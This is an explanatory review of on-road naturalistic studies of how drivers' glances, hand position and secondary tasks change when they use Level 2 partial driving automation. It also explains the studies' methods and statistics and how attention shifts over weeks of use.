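# Naturalistic studies of driver attention during extended use of partial driving automation

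## What does partial automation ask of the driver, and how is attention recorded on the road?

Partial driving automation is a feature of ordinary cars that steers and controls speed together for long stretches of road, while the driver constantly watches traffic and stays ready to take over. Examples include Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and Volvo's Pilot Assist. SAE International, an engineering society, classifies these systems as Level 2 in its standard J3016, which runs from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere).

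Since the mid-2010s, several research groups have tried to find out whether people do this. They put cameras in such cars and let people drive where and when they liked for weeks or months. Studies like these, with no experimenter in the car and no set task, are called naturalistic studies.

### The car's share of the work and the driver's

Partial automation combines two functions. The first, adaptive cruise control (ACC), holds a speed the driver chooses and slows the car to keep a set gap behind a slower vehicle. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) examined five car models for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Their gap settings were roughly two to three seconds of travel. The systems relied on forward-facing radar, and none reacted directly to traffic ahead in the next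 lane, so the driver had to notice when a car was about to cut in.

The second function is steering. Dunn, Dingus and Soccolich (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Technology*, distinguish lane-keep assist, which nudges the car back once it starts to drift over a lane marking, from lane centering, which tracks the markings and steers continuously to hold the middle of the lane. Under the SAE standard, ACC combined with lane centering makes a Level 2 system, but lane-keep assist does not qualify because the driver is still steering. Dunn and colleagues nevertheless pooled both under "L2", and several of the cars in their data had only lane-keep assist, so some of their "Level 2" driving was not partial automation by the SAE standard.

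Under J3016, the driver has three jobs: to do whatever part of driving the system does not do, to supervise the system and step in when safety requires, and to decide when to use it. The third is harder than it sounds. The manufacturers of the five models meant their systems for highways in clear weather, but Russell and colleagues point out that a system meant only for highways may work anywhere with lane markings. In *Considering the Human Across Levels of Automation*, Seppelt, Reimer and colleagues found that the conditions for each function in the Tesla Model S manual varied with speed, road curvature, the quality of the markings and the software version. Of 13 Tesla owners who answered their questionnaire, six had learned about Autopilot from the manual. Seven said they frequently used it in rain or snow, which the manual lists as harmful to its performance. The sample is very small,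 but the answers suggest that access to the rules doesn't ensure that drivers follow them.

### Hands on the wheel, or eyes on the road

Driver monitoring, the car's sensing of the driver, relies on outward signs because no car can measure attention itself. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024) describes the main ones: turning force on the steering wheel, touch on the rim, and head or eye movements tracked by cameras. When the car doesn't detect enough of these signs, it issues an attention reminder, an alert to hold the wheel or look at the road, which grows more insistent if the driver ignores it. Some cars eventually slow down and impose a lockout, which bars the driver from using the automation for a set period or for the rest of the trip.

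Most early systems required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. In the 2020 Tesla Model 3 that Mueller and colleagues studied, the sensors detected a driver's hands only if they moved the wheel slightly. A driver could get a reminder despite resting both hands lightly on the wheel, and might avoid one while reading a phone by tugging the wheel now and then.

Hands-free systems monitor the driver with a camera instead of checking for hands on the wheel. In *Drivers' Response to Automation Initiated Disengagement in Real-World Hands-Free Driving*, Gershon, Mehler and Reimer describe Super Cruise in the Cadillac CT6, which allows driving without hands or feet on mapped, limited-access highways and estimates attention from the driver's head pose. Head pose is a closer measure of attention than hands on the wheel, though a driver can face forward while looking down.

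Seppelt and colleagues make a more basic objection to the hands-on rule. If the driver must keep making small steering inputs, the system arguably only assists with steering rather than automating it, and it becomes unclear what the driver and the system are each doing. Sharing the steering may keep drivers involved, but it may also teach them to leave their hands off the wheel until the warning comes.

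### Why researchers expected trouble

*Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024) traces concern about how well people supervise automation to Mackworth's 1948 work on how poorly people keep watch over long periods, and to Bainbridge's 1983 "ironies of automation". Bainbridge's irony is that designers bring in a machine because it should do the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it does. As the machine becomes more reliable, that person has fewer errors to catch.

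Driving experiments found a similar effect. Dunn and colleagues cite a series by Young and Stanton in which drivers using automation such as ACC responded 1 to 1.5 seconds more slowly to an unexpected failure. At 70 mph, a car covers 100 to 150 feet in that time. But most such experiments were short, took place in simulators or on test tracks, and involved people who knew that something might happen. They could not show how drivers behave after dozens of trips, or whether any change by then reflects complacency, learning or fatigue.

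### How a naturalistic study is made

Naturalistic driving studies predate partial automation. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute describes its 100-Car study as the first large one. It followed 241 drivers in and around Washington, DC, for 12 to 13 months each and covered two million miles. Its purpose was to capture the moments before crashes and near-crashes. Studies of automation use much the same equipment, but researchers mostly need to observe uneventful driving.

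*MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (Fridman, Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes one such installation. A small computer in the trunk draws power through the car's diagnostic port. It wakes when it detects a particular message on the CAN bus, the internal network over which a car's components exchange data. Three or four cameras record the driver's face, the cabin, the road ahead and, in some cars, the instrument display at 30 frames a second. A GPS unit records location, and a motion sensor records acceleration. The team disabled all transmission to the bus so that the recorder could read the car's data without sending it commands.

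The car's data bus carries speed, braking, steering and sometimes whether the automation is on, but carmakers publish little about what the messages mean. Virginia Tech's researchers worked around this by pointing a camera at the instrument panel and training a neural network to recognize each system's icons. Dunn and colleagues excluded six cars because the network misread their displays, and differences in vehicles and icon layouts left the team with 30 of its 50 recruits.

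Coders then go through short video clips frame by frame and label where the driver's eyes point, where the hands are and what else the driver is doing. At 30 frames a second, ten seconds of driving requires 300 labels for gaze alone. Virginia Tech's coders had to agree with an expert's labels at least 90 percent of the time before starting on new material, and they worked shifts of six hours at most because watching video for hours also requires sustained attention. In the Model 3 study, a senior coder rechecked a random 30 percent of the clips, and a lead annotator at MIT rechecked another 10 percent.

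Coding video by hand is slow, which limits how much of the driving researchers can examine. For the study of people's own cars, Dunn and colleagues coded 808 ordinary ten-second clips, or about two and a quarter hours, from 30 people who each drove for roughly a year. Steering and speed automation were on together for only 33 minutes of the coded driving. Fridman and colleagues object that hand coding leaves the vast majority of the driving unexamined. They had 2.2 billion frames of face video and proposed labeling them with software.

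Morando, Victor and Dozza (2019), in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, used eye trackers in ten Volvos in Sweden to classify each glance automatically as on or off the car's path. They obtained about 163 hours of usable driving from 17 people. To clean the raw signal, they filled in any apparent glance shorter than 0.15 seconds, which is too short for a real fixation, and removed off-path "glances" under 0.3 seconds as blinks. The resulting pattern for manual driving agreed well with hand-coded data from two older American studies, which is decent evidence that the trackers worked. The Volvos had ACC and a reactive lane-keeping aid, so the caution about labels applies here too.

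Russell and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers acted differently at first with a camera pointed at their face, but adapted in less than an hour. This is reassuring about the cameras, but it doesn't address other ways that volunteering for a study might affect how people drive.

### Whose car, and for how long

Perez and colleagues list eight data sets from on-road studies of Level 2 systems. Four of the sets come from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Virginia Tech.

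Carmakers, suppliers and insurers support MIT's Advanced Vehicle Technology study through a consortium and get access to its data. The study began enrolling Tesla owners in the Boston area in February 2016 and had 17 of their cars by the time Seppelt and colleagues wrote. Fridman and colleagues report 29 vehicles, 122 drivers and 511,638 miles in the study. By its tenth anniversary, the consortium had more than 25 member organizations and hundreds of terabytes of data, according to MIT's *Celebrating an academic-industry collaboration to advance vehicle technology* (2025).

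Virginia Tech has run several studies. One followed owners in their own cars for a year, and another lent cars to 120 drivers for four weeks each. Dunn and colleagues analyzed both, and Russell and colleagues analyzed the second, so their findings on lent cars come from the same recordings. Virginia Tech also funded its own study because Level 2 systems had spread beyond luxury models. *VTTI L2 Naturalistic Driving Study* describes this study, which aimed to produce a data set that others can use for many questions and grew to 249 vehicles.

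In the newest study, also an NHTSA project, Fincannon and Weaver plan to follow 144 owners in Washington, Denver and Seattle for up to 18 months each, covering six models from six makers (*Field Data Collection with Consumer Available Driver Support Systems*). The cars have a dedicated driver-monitoring camera, and the data will be open to outside researchers. Volunteers sign up for six months at first and can earn up to $1,100, according to the recruitment page, Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Daisy Research Study*.

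These programs and a few smaller ones use four designs, which see different parts of a driver's life with the automation.

Recording owners in their own cars comes closest to real use, because they chose the car and keep driving it after the novelty has gone. However, these recordings usually miss owners' early use of the system. Virginia Tech's owners, for example, already knew and trusted their systems when they enrolled. Owners also drive different models, so differences between systems are mixed with differences between the people who buy them.

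In a field trial, volunteers borrow an instrumented car for a fixed period, often four weeks, so the data cover their early use of the automation. In one trial, most of the 120 borrowers had little or no experience with driving automation. Each got a test drive and about an hour and a half of instruction, meant to resemble a dealer's handover. They all drove one of the same five models, which makes comparison easier. But the trial ended just as habits may have been forming, and the borrowers were a select group. They had clean enough records to drive a state-owned vehicle and covered at least 60 miles every weekday. They also earned more if they drove more than 1,200 miles, though nothing extra for using the automation.

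Commuting trials are even smaller. Perez and colleagues list one by Gaspar and Carney in Iowa City, with ten participants, one Tesla Model S and one week of driving. Studying only the drive to work keeps the road and the hour nearly constant, so traffic is less likely to explain a difference between driving with and without automation. But these trials include few drivers, cover one kind of trip and don't run for long.

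The last design uses logs that modern cars keep of their own operation, with no video of the driver. A manufacturer or research group can collect these logs from a whole fleet. Orlovska and colleagues followed 132 Volvos in Gothenburg for seven months and, in a second study, 218 across China, Sweden and the United States. Perez and colleagues' own analysis similarly used vehicle network data from 47 Subarus in Virginia Tech's self-funded study, covering 20,043 activations over 49,655 trips. Human coders could not review that much driving, and the logs show when, where and how long people use the system. But they do not record glances, and researchers have to infer even simple facts about the driver. For instance, Perez and colleagues assumed that the driver had switched the automation off if braking or a steering movement of more than 3.5 degrees occurred in the three seconds before it switched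 off.

### Glances, hands and tasks

Most of these studies follow the international standard ISO 15007-1, which defines a glance as starting when the eyes begin moving toward an area and ending when they leave it.

Take an invented ten-second clip. The driver looks at the road for 3.0 seconds, at a display for 0.8, at the road for 2.2, at a phone for 2.4 and at the road again for 1.6. The usual measures come out like this:

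- Total eyes-off-road time is 0.8 + 2.4 = 3.2 seconds.
- The share of time off-road is 3.2 out of 10, or 32 percent.
- The mean off-road glance lasts 3.2 ÷ 2 = 1.6 seconds.
- One of the two off-road glances exceeds 2 seconds, so the share of long glances is 50 percent.

None of these measures is enough on its own. Four glances of 0.8 seconds would give the same 32 percent, but with a mean of 0.8 seconds and no long glances, and most people would call that checking things rather than reading messages. The two-second threshold comes from earlier crash studies, and it is unclear how well it applies to a car that is steering itself. Morando and colleagues also measure the share of on-road glances shorter than one second, because so brief a look at the road may be too short to take anything in.

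Short clips also cut glances off. The opening 3.0-second glance at the road may be the end of a much longer one, because the clip doesn't show when it began. Morando and colleagues discarded such fragments.

The larger difficulty is what counts as off-road, and on this the studies disagree.

| Where the driver looks | Dunn and colleagues | Russell and colleagues | Gershon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
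| Mirrors | Off-road, but driving-related | On-road | Off-road |
| Instrument panel | Off-road, but driving-related | Off-road | Off-road |
| Center screen or phone | Off-road | Off-road | Off-road |
| Over the shoulder | Off-road, but driving-related | Off-road | Left out |
| Eyes closed, longer than a blink | Off-road | Off-road | Left out |

Dunn and colleagues count a mirror check as a look away from the road, while Russell and colleagues count the same check, in the same recording of a lent car, as a look at the road. Morando and colleagues are stricter than either and count anything outside an ellipse 20 degrees wide and 14 degrees high around the road center as off-path. Percentages from different papers can't be compared without first checking how each one classifies glances.

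Dunn and colleagues partly solve the problem by reporting a second set of figures for glances unrelated to driving. If the display in the invented clip is the instrument panel, these figures exclude the 0.8-second glance. The driver then looks better on one measure, as the share of time falls to 24 percent, but worse on two, as the mean rises to 2.4 seconds and the share of long glances to 100 percent. The rule is hard to apply in a Model 3, because speed, music, navigation and Autopilot's warnings share one central screen.

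Hand position is simpler to record. Gershon and colleagues label every frame as no hands, one hand or two hands on the wheel, or as not visible, and report each as a share of time. Hands-free driving means driving with no hands on the wheel, whether or not the system permits it.

Secondary tasks are anything the driver does that is not driving. Some researchers measure the share of time a driver spends on them. Others, including Dunn and colleagues, record only whether a task appears anywhere in the clip. Under that method, the invented clip counts as a yes, just as it would if the driver had held the phone for all ten seconds. Longer clips also produce higher yes-or-no figures, because a task is more likely to appear in them. Russell and colleagues warn that their high rates come from 15-second windows, whereas an earlier national study used six-second windows. They also count monitoring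 the instrument panel as a non-driving task, though it is arguably part of the job for someone supervising automation. Visual-manual tasks, such as texting, need the eyes and hands together and worry safety researchers most.

### Comparing drivers with themselves

Many of the results are odds ratios. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Suppose that a phone appears in 40 of 100 clips with the automation on and in 25 of 100 with it off. The odds are 40/60, or 0.67, with the automation on and 25/75, or 0.33, with it off, so the odds ratio is 2. But the phone is only 1.6 times as common with the automation on, because 40 percent is 1.6 times 25 percent. For frequent behaviors, the odds ratio always makes the difference look larger than the ratio of percentages does, so it is easy to misread.

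Russell and colleagues estimated that the odds of having more of the automation switched on in rain were 0.53 times those in clear weather. The 95 percent confidence interval, a range that shows how uncertain the estimate is, runs from 0.39 to 0.70. A value of 1 would mean no difference, and the whole interval lies below 1, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

That calculation goes wrong if it treats every clip as independent, because clips from the same driver resemble each other. Suppose the automation has no effect on two drivers, Anna and Ben. Anna handles her phone in half of her clips and Ben in a tenth of his, whether or not the automation is on. Anna likes the automation and supplies 80 clips with it on and 20 with it off, while Ben supplies 20 with it on and 80 with it off. When their clips are pooled, the phone appears in 42 of 100 clips with automation and 18 of 100 without,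 an odds ratio of 3.3. The difference arises only because Anna, who handles her phone more often, also uses the automation more.

A mixed-effects model deals with this by giving each driver a baseline of their own. In its simplest form,

log odds of a task = *a* + *b* × (automation on) + *u*(driver)

where *a* is the typical driver's level with the automation off, *u* is how far a particular driver sits above or below it, and *b* is the change that goes with the automation. Raising *e* to the power *b* gives the odds ratio. With Anna's and Ben's baselines in the model, the result moves much closer to 1. The model also widens the confidence interval where it should, since a hundred clips of Anna say a lot about Anna and little about drivers in general. That matters with real data: the 14 Super Cruise drivers of Gershon and colleagues supplied anywhere from 0 to 52 of the 265 events in which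 the system handed back control.

Researchers can also account for differences between drivers when they sample and weight the data. For the owners' cars, Dunn and colleagues matched each clip recorded with automation on to one from the same driver with automation available but off. Both clips came from the same kind of day, at a similar speed and time of day, and no trip supplied more than one clip. Morando and colleagues weighted their data so that people who drove more did not dominate the totals. When a model with a separate baseline for each driver did not converge, Dunn and colleagues used one without those baselines, and the resulting estimates are less reliable.

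## Do drivers look away more when the automation is on?

In most studies that compared driving with the automation on and off, drivers looked away from the road more when it was on. The size of the difference depended on who was driving, and it was larger for the longest glances than for the average glance. Most of the cars date from 2014 to 2022, so the findings describe behavior with the systems of those years.

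### Owners and borrowers

Dunn and colleagues made the most careful comparison by coding matched clips from 30 Virginia owners. The owners' cars were model years 2014 to 2017, twelve were Teslas, and all the systems required hands on the wheel.

The owners had their eyes off the road 20.3 percent of the time with speed and steering automation both on, and 13.0 percent of the time with the automation off. These figures include glances at mirrors and the instrument panel. Glances unrelated to driving took up 10.7 percent of the time with the automation on and 4.4 percent with it off, so they account for most of the increase. The odds that a clip contained a task for the eyes or hands were 1.8 times as high with the automation on (confidence interval 1.2 to 2.7). Tasks such as talking to a passenger showed no significant difference.

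Long glances differed even more. In clips with at least one off-road glance, 4.4 percent of off-road glances lasted over two seconds with the automation on, compared with 0.2 percent with it off. But there were only 129 such clips with the automation off, with about 2.5 off-road glances each, so 0.2 percent of the roughly 330 glances is less than one glance. The same calculation gives about 18 long glances out of 415 with the automation on. The difference is statistically significant, but the 22-to-1 ratio is too unreliable to quote because there were so few long glances with the automation off.

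Neither ACC nor the steering function alone significantly changed how much owners looked away. With only ACC on, they looked away 14.8 percent of the time, against 13.0 percent in the matched clips. With only the steering function on, they looked away slightly less than without it, but that comparison used about 70 clips per condition. Still, it is plausible that drivers stay more involved when they control either speed or steering than when both are automated.

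Noble, Miles and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, made the same kind of comparison for 19 Virginia owners. They too found that drivers spent more time looking away with the automation on, and were more likely to be browsing on their phones. But both papers appear to draw on the same program of 50 owners' cars, so they probably share drivers, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between separate studies.

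The 120 people who borrowed cars for four weeks, by contrast, did not look away more when the automation was on. Dunn and colleagues found that their eyes were off the road 16.8 percent of the time with both functions on, 14.7 percent with one on and 18.1 percent with neither. The difference between both and neither was not significant. Long glances were about as common with both functions on (3.4 percent) as with neither (3.3 percent). Secondary tasks appeared in 60 percent of clips with the automation on and 69 percent of clips of manual driving.

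Dunn and colleagues suggest that the borrowers, most of them new to such systems, did not yet trust the automation. This explanation implies that drivers change over time, which needs separate evidence. The groups also differed in training and in how the researchers chose the clips. Drivers may also simply relax as they get used to a car. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior*, secondary tasks became more common over time whether or not the automation was in use.

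The wider literature broadly agrees with the findings on owners. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies with 1,482 participants, 19 on the road and 22 in simulators. Drivers were more likely to glance away and to take up other tasks with partial automation on. The pooled studies showed no significant difference in mental workload, which doesn't fit well with the idea that people look away because the automation leaves them with spare capacity. The visual behavior result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size, since the category combines off-road glances with measures of how widely the eyes roam.

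### Glances at the touchscreen

In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) studied touchscreen use, a common distraction, using logs from more than 100 Mercedes-Benz test cars recorded between October 2021 and January 2022. Employees drove the cars for testing, transfers and leisure. A camera behind the steering wheel tracked the driver's eyes and assigned each glance to an area of the cabin. It correctly identified over 90 percent of glances at the center touchscreen, but it stored no video for human coders to check.

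The researchers divided the logs into sequences of touches with no pause longer than ten seconds. They excluded sequences for several reasons, including a passenger in the car, a change in the automation level or long gaps in the eye tracking. That left 10,139 of 30,158 sequences. Of these, 8,655 were from manual driving, 770 from driving with ACC alone and 714 from driving with ACC and lane centering.

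The mean glance at the screen was 12 percent longer with ACC than in manual driving, and 20 percent longer with both functions. For a typical sequence, the modeled mean rose from about 1.25 seconds in manual driving to about 1.5 seconds with both. The odds that a sequence contained a glance longer than two seconds rose far more, to 2.7 times the manual level with ACC and 3.6 times with both.

These are odds, so they overstate the change in how often sequences contained a long glance. The model's coefficients imply that a typical manual sequence had about a 28 percent chance of containing one. The chance was just over half with ACC and 59 percent with both functions, so the probability roughly doubled. The odds increased by 263 percent, which the paper's discussion mistakenly describes as an increase in probability.

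A follow-up study, *Multitasking while Driving* (Ebel, Lingenfelder and Vogelsang, 2023), extended the data to a full year and 31,378 sequences. With both functions on, the mean glance was 36 percent longer than in manual driving, and the odds of a long glance were again 3.6 times the manual level. With ACC alone, those odds were 1.6 times the manual level. The researchers had changed their models and removed sequences in which the driver never looked back and forth between screen and road, so the rise from 20 to 36 percent doesn't show that drivers became less careful. Because the two data sets overlap, the follow-up is not an independent replication.

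Drivers also used the screen for more demanding tasks. In the first data set, the odds that a sequence included use of the map were 2.3 times as high with both functions on as in manual driving, while use of ordinary buttons barely changed. Using a map takes more looking than pressing a button, so drivers seem to have saved some of the harder tasks for when the car was steering.

Every sequence starts with a touch, so the data show what drivers did once they were using the screen, but not how often they turned to it. The 2022 abstract's claim that drivers were more likely to engage in touchscreen tasks therefore goes beyond what this design can establish. The drivers were also a carmaker's employees in test cars. Some may have been testing the screen itself, and many probably knew the automation better than an ordinary buyer would.

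### Why the average can hide the longest glances

In the Mercedes data, the average glance away from the road was a fifth longer with the automation on, while the chance of a long glance doubled. Other studies show a similar difference between the two measures, which explains part of their apparent disagreement.

Gaspar and Carney (2019) ran the week-long Iowa trial reported in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, with ten commuters driving a Tesla Model S on a busy stretch of interstate. They asked the drivers to use Autopilot as much as they felt comfortable with. Overall, drivers spent 74 percent of their glance time on the forward road and 13 percent on the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, they made longer single glances away from the road. Their maximum eyes-off-road time was also longer when the researchers added up glances away that came close together. But the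 total time off the road did not increase, as Vasta and Biondi point out.

The smaller sample of Virginia owners shows the same pattern. Ebel and colleagues report that the average length of these drivers' off-road glances did not change significantly with the automation on, but glances longer than two seconds became more likely.

The mean length of off-road glances can stay almost the same even when a driver takes a much longer look away from the road. Suppose a driver makes 20 off-road glances of 0.8 seconds each. If one of them becomes a three-second look at a phone, the mean rises to 0.91 seconds. If the driver also makes five half-second checks of the instrument panel to see whether the automation is still on, the mean falls back to 0.83 seconds, although the look at the phone still lasts three seconds. Supervising an automated system calls for such checks, so a driver can do more monitoring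 and take longer looks at a phone on the same trip.

Morando and colleagues object to means for a more general reason. Most off-road glances are short and a few are very long, so the mean describes neither kind well. They propose a reference model that describes the whole distribution of glance lengths with a formula. For glances away from the car's path, a lognormal curve fitted their Swedish data closely, both with and without assistance:

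*f*(*x*) = 1 / (*xσ*√(2π)) × exp(−(ln *x* − *μ*)² / (2*σ*²))

Here *x* is the length of a glance in seconds, *μ* sets the middle of the distribution and *σ* sets its spread. The median glance lasts *e* to the power *μ*, and the mean is *e* to the power (*μ* + *σ*²/2). Because *σ* can change while *μ* stays the same, the long glances can multiply without any change in the median. The following values are invented, with a median of 0.8 seconds in both columns:

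| | Spread *σ* = 0.5 | Spread *σ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Median glance | 0.80 s | 0.80 s |
| Mean glance | 0.91 s | 0.96 s |
| Glances over 2 seconds | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Glances over 3 seconds | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Share of off-road time spent in glances over 2 seconds | 9% | 18% |

With the automation on, the mean glance lengthens by 0.05 seconds, which a small study could easily miss. Glances over two seconds become nearly twice as common, and those over three seconds become more than three times as common.

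The last row matters most for safety. A car ahead can brake at any moment, and during a long glance away, the driver is more likely to miss the braking and may take longer to look back. Dunn and colleagues cite a 2006 analysis of manual driving in which the risk of a crash or near-crash doubled when drivers' eyes were off the road for more than two seconds in total.

Morando and colleagues found that drivers spent a smaller share of time looking at the road center with ACC and lane-keeping aid on. Glances away of more than two seconds were not significantly more common (*p* = 0.06). But the manual driving data came from eight people and the assisted driving data from twelve, with only three people in both groups, so any difference could be due to the drivers rather than the automation. The reference model is therefore more useful for describing glances than for testing the effect of automation.

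The finding that individual looks at the road were longer with assistance on is also hard to reconcile with the lower total share of time on the road center. The paper's explanation is that the share depends on the number of glances as well as their length. That doesn't quite work, because looks at the road and looks away alternate, so longer looks at the road, with looks away about the same, should raise the share. The discrepancy may come from the calculations, because the glance distributions give each driver equal weight, while the comparison of shares gives more weight to people who drove more.

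### Is it the automation or the easy road?

Drivers decide when to switch the automation on. If they choose quiet, straight highways, where they would look away more anyway, then part of any difference between driving with the automation on and off is due to the road.

Drivers are selective about where they use the automation. *Behavioral Adaptation to Driving Automation Systems* (Noble, 2020) found that Virginia owners tended to activate the systems more often on suitable roads. In both groups that Dunn and colleagues studied, drivers used the two functions together mostly on divided roads and interstates, and seldom in unstable traffic.

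Attention also varies with the situation. In the Swedish data, drivers looked at the road center more when a vehicle was within 50 meters ahead, though this increase was smaller with assistance on. They also generally looked at the road center more at night than by day. *Investigating Driver Behavior in Complex Traffic Situations While Driving Partially Automated Vehicles* (Köning, Miličić and Bogenberger, 2026) recorded 20 drivers in real city traffic, with experts labeling how complex each situation was. As complexity increased, drivers' eyes ranged more widely from side to side and made fewer guiding fixations, which are looks along the path ahead that help with steering. Drivers also braked more often but less hard. These trends were small, and the results do not compare driving with and without the automation.

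The city results are still relevant to the objection, because they show that it can work in either direction. Careful drivers look around more on a crowded street, and a study that counts glances at mirrors, or at anything outside a narrow area ahead, as off-road will record some of those glances as looking away. Comparing automated driving on a quiet highway with manual driving in heavy traffic could then make the effect of automation look too small.

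The studies dealt with the problem to different degrees:

| Study | What was the same with automation on and off | What could still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Dunn and colleagues, owners | Driver, speed within 5 mph, time of day, weekday or weekend | Road type, traffic, the driver's plans |
| Dunn and colleagues, borrowers | Speed above 40 mph, visible lane markings | Exact speed, traffic, time of day |
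| Ebel and colleagues | Speed band, straight or curved road | Road type, traffic, driver |
| Gaspar and Carney | Commute on one stretch of interstate | Traffic at the time |
| Morando and colleagues | Straight road, speed above 37 mph | Most of the drivers |

Matching clips on speed also removes much of the difference in road type. Two clips of the same person at 65 mph on weekday mornings probably both come from a highway, though at 40 mph one could be from a highway and the other from a suburban street. In the matched clips, the owners still looked away over 50% more with the automation on.

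The Mercedes data allow a more direct test, because the researchers compared manual and automated driving within bands of speed. On straight roads, the mean glance at the screen was 17 percent longer with both functions on at up to 50 km/h (31 mph), 26 percent longer between 50 and 100 km/h, and 17 percent longer above 100 km/h. Based on the model's coefficients, the odds of a long glance were about 2.7, 4.7 and 3.2 times the manual level in those bands. The overall figure was 3.6, so taking speed into account hardly weakens the result. The results were less regular on curves, where the difference in long glances was significant only above 50 km/h.

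In the same model, the odds of a long glance at the screen during manual driving on straight roads were about 40 percent lower above 100 km/h than below 50 km/h. If drivers use the automation mostly at high speed, speed by itself should make long glances rarer when it is on. Straight roads should have the opposite effect, since drivers took fewer long glances in curves.

In these logs, unlike in the matched clips, part of the difference could come from an employee who often uses the automation and also tends to stare at the screen. This is because the model gives each trip its own baseline but doesn't link trips by the same driver.

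The borrowed cars provide a rough check on whether easy roads explain the difference. Borrowers used the automation mainly on highways, and the researchers did not match those clips for traffic or time of day. If easy roads were enough to make drivers look away more, the borrowers should have looked away more with the automation on, but they did not. This is not decisive, because new users' caution could have canceled out the effect. Together with the matched clips and the speed bands, however, it makes easy roads an unlikely explanation for the whole difference.

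A driver's intentions are harder to rule out as an explanation. Someone who wants to answer a message may switch the automation on first. Dunn and colleagues raise this possibility, and add that if drivers are going to do something else, the best time is when the car is handling speed and steering. If drivers plan this way, the automation might change when they pick up their phones without changing how often they do. Matching clips by speed and time of day can't distinguish this shift in timing from a real increase in distraction. That would require comparing the same people's total phone use with and without the system in their car.

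## How does behavior change between the first weeks of use and later ones?

The difference between owners and borrowers in Virginia suggests that drivers may relax as they get used to the automation. Testing this requires recording the same drivers in their first weeks of use and again later.

### Ten drivers in a borrowed Volvo

*Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021) reports on ten volunteers who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, ran the study with MIT's AgeLab. Drivers could use adaptive cruise control (ACC) by itself or Pilot Assist, which adds lane centering and requires hands on the wheel. The researchers looked for drivers handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel.

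At first, drivers behaved much the same with Pilot Assist as they did when driving manually. By the end of the trial, they were far more likely to take both hands off the wheel or manipulate a phone with Pilot Assist on than in manual driving. With ACC alone, these behaviors were about as common as in manual driving, or less common.

The figures for this trial changed after publication. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally described 20 drivers, ten of them in a Range Rover Evoque that had only ACC. It reported that the Volvo drivers became more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel with Pilot Assist as when driving manually. The researchers then found errors in how coders had labeled the Volvo video. They recoded all of it and dropped the Range Rover data, which had not gone through the same checks.

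According to a correction note at the top of the article, drivers were more than 3 times as likely to be handling electronics or driving hands-free after a month as at the start, and 17 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel. The second figure probably compares Pilot Assist with manual driving, not with the start of the trial. When the team later reanalyzed these ten drivers, the odds of hands-free driving with Pilot Assist in the last two weeks were 17 times those in manual driving, but about 10 times those with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks.

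### The same four weeks with three groups

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) added 19 drivers to the original ten, using the same two cars. A Volvo dealer updated the software twice during the trial, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The ten original drivers (group A) took part before either update, ten more (group B) between the updates, and the other nine (group C) after both. All 29 commuted in the Boston area, and 22 had never driven a car with ACC. Each had about 90 minutes of training and then used the car as their own.

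The analysis covers 138.8 hours and about 8,600 miles, all on limited-access highways at more than 25 mph. For each second, the data show whether the driver was doing a visual-manual task and whether both hands were off the wheel. Visual-manual tasks included holding or using a phone, pressing the car's buttons, eating, drinking, grooming, reading and reaching for things. The researchers did not measure glances, so a driver who ate while watching the road counts the same as one who looked away.

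The table gives the share of driving time that each group spent on these tasks.

| Group | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| B | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| C | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

If the trial had ended after two weeks, with only groups A and B, the researchers might well have concluded that partial automation makes people more attentive. Drivers in group A spent less than half as much of their time on visual-manual tasks with Pilot Assist as without it, and group B's share was also much lower with it. The odds of eating, grooming and similar tasks with Pilot Assist were 0.46 times those in manual driving for group A and 0.27 times for group B. Both of these reductions were statistically significant, with confidence intervals entirely below 1.

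Two weeks later, the comparison had reversed. In group B, the odds of a visual-manual task were 3.3 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving (confidence interval 2.0 to 5.5). In group A, they were 1.2 times as high (0.8 to 1.8), a difference that could be due to chance.

Averaging over the whole month would also hide the reversal. When each half is weighted by its hours of driving, group A spent about 11 percent of its time on these tasks with Pilot Assist and 14 percent without it, while group B spent about 11 and 12 percent. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) states that all three groups did such things more often with Pilot Assist than without. This is true of all three in the last two weeks, but not of groups A and B over the whole month.

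Some of the increase may have nothing to do with automation. Group A also became more distracted in manual driving, perhaps because the drivers had got used to the car, as may have happened in the six- to eight-week study by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety (2023). To allow for this, one can divide the change with Pilot Assist by the change in manual driving:

- In group A, the odds of a visual-manual task rose to 3.28 times their earlier level with Pilot Assist and to 1.39 times in manual driving. The increase specific to Pilot Assist is 3.28 ÷ 1.39, or about 2.4.
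- In group B, the same calculation is 4.37 ÷ 0.87, or about 5.0.
- In group C, it is 0.91 ÷ 1.53, or about 0.6. The gap between the two kinds of driving narrowed, mostly because manual driving became more distracted.

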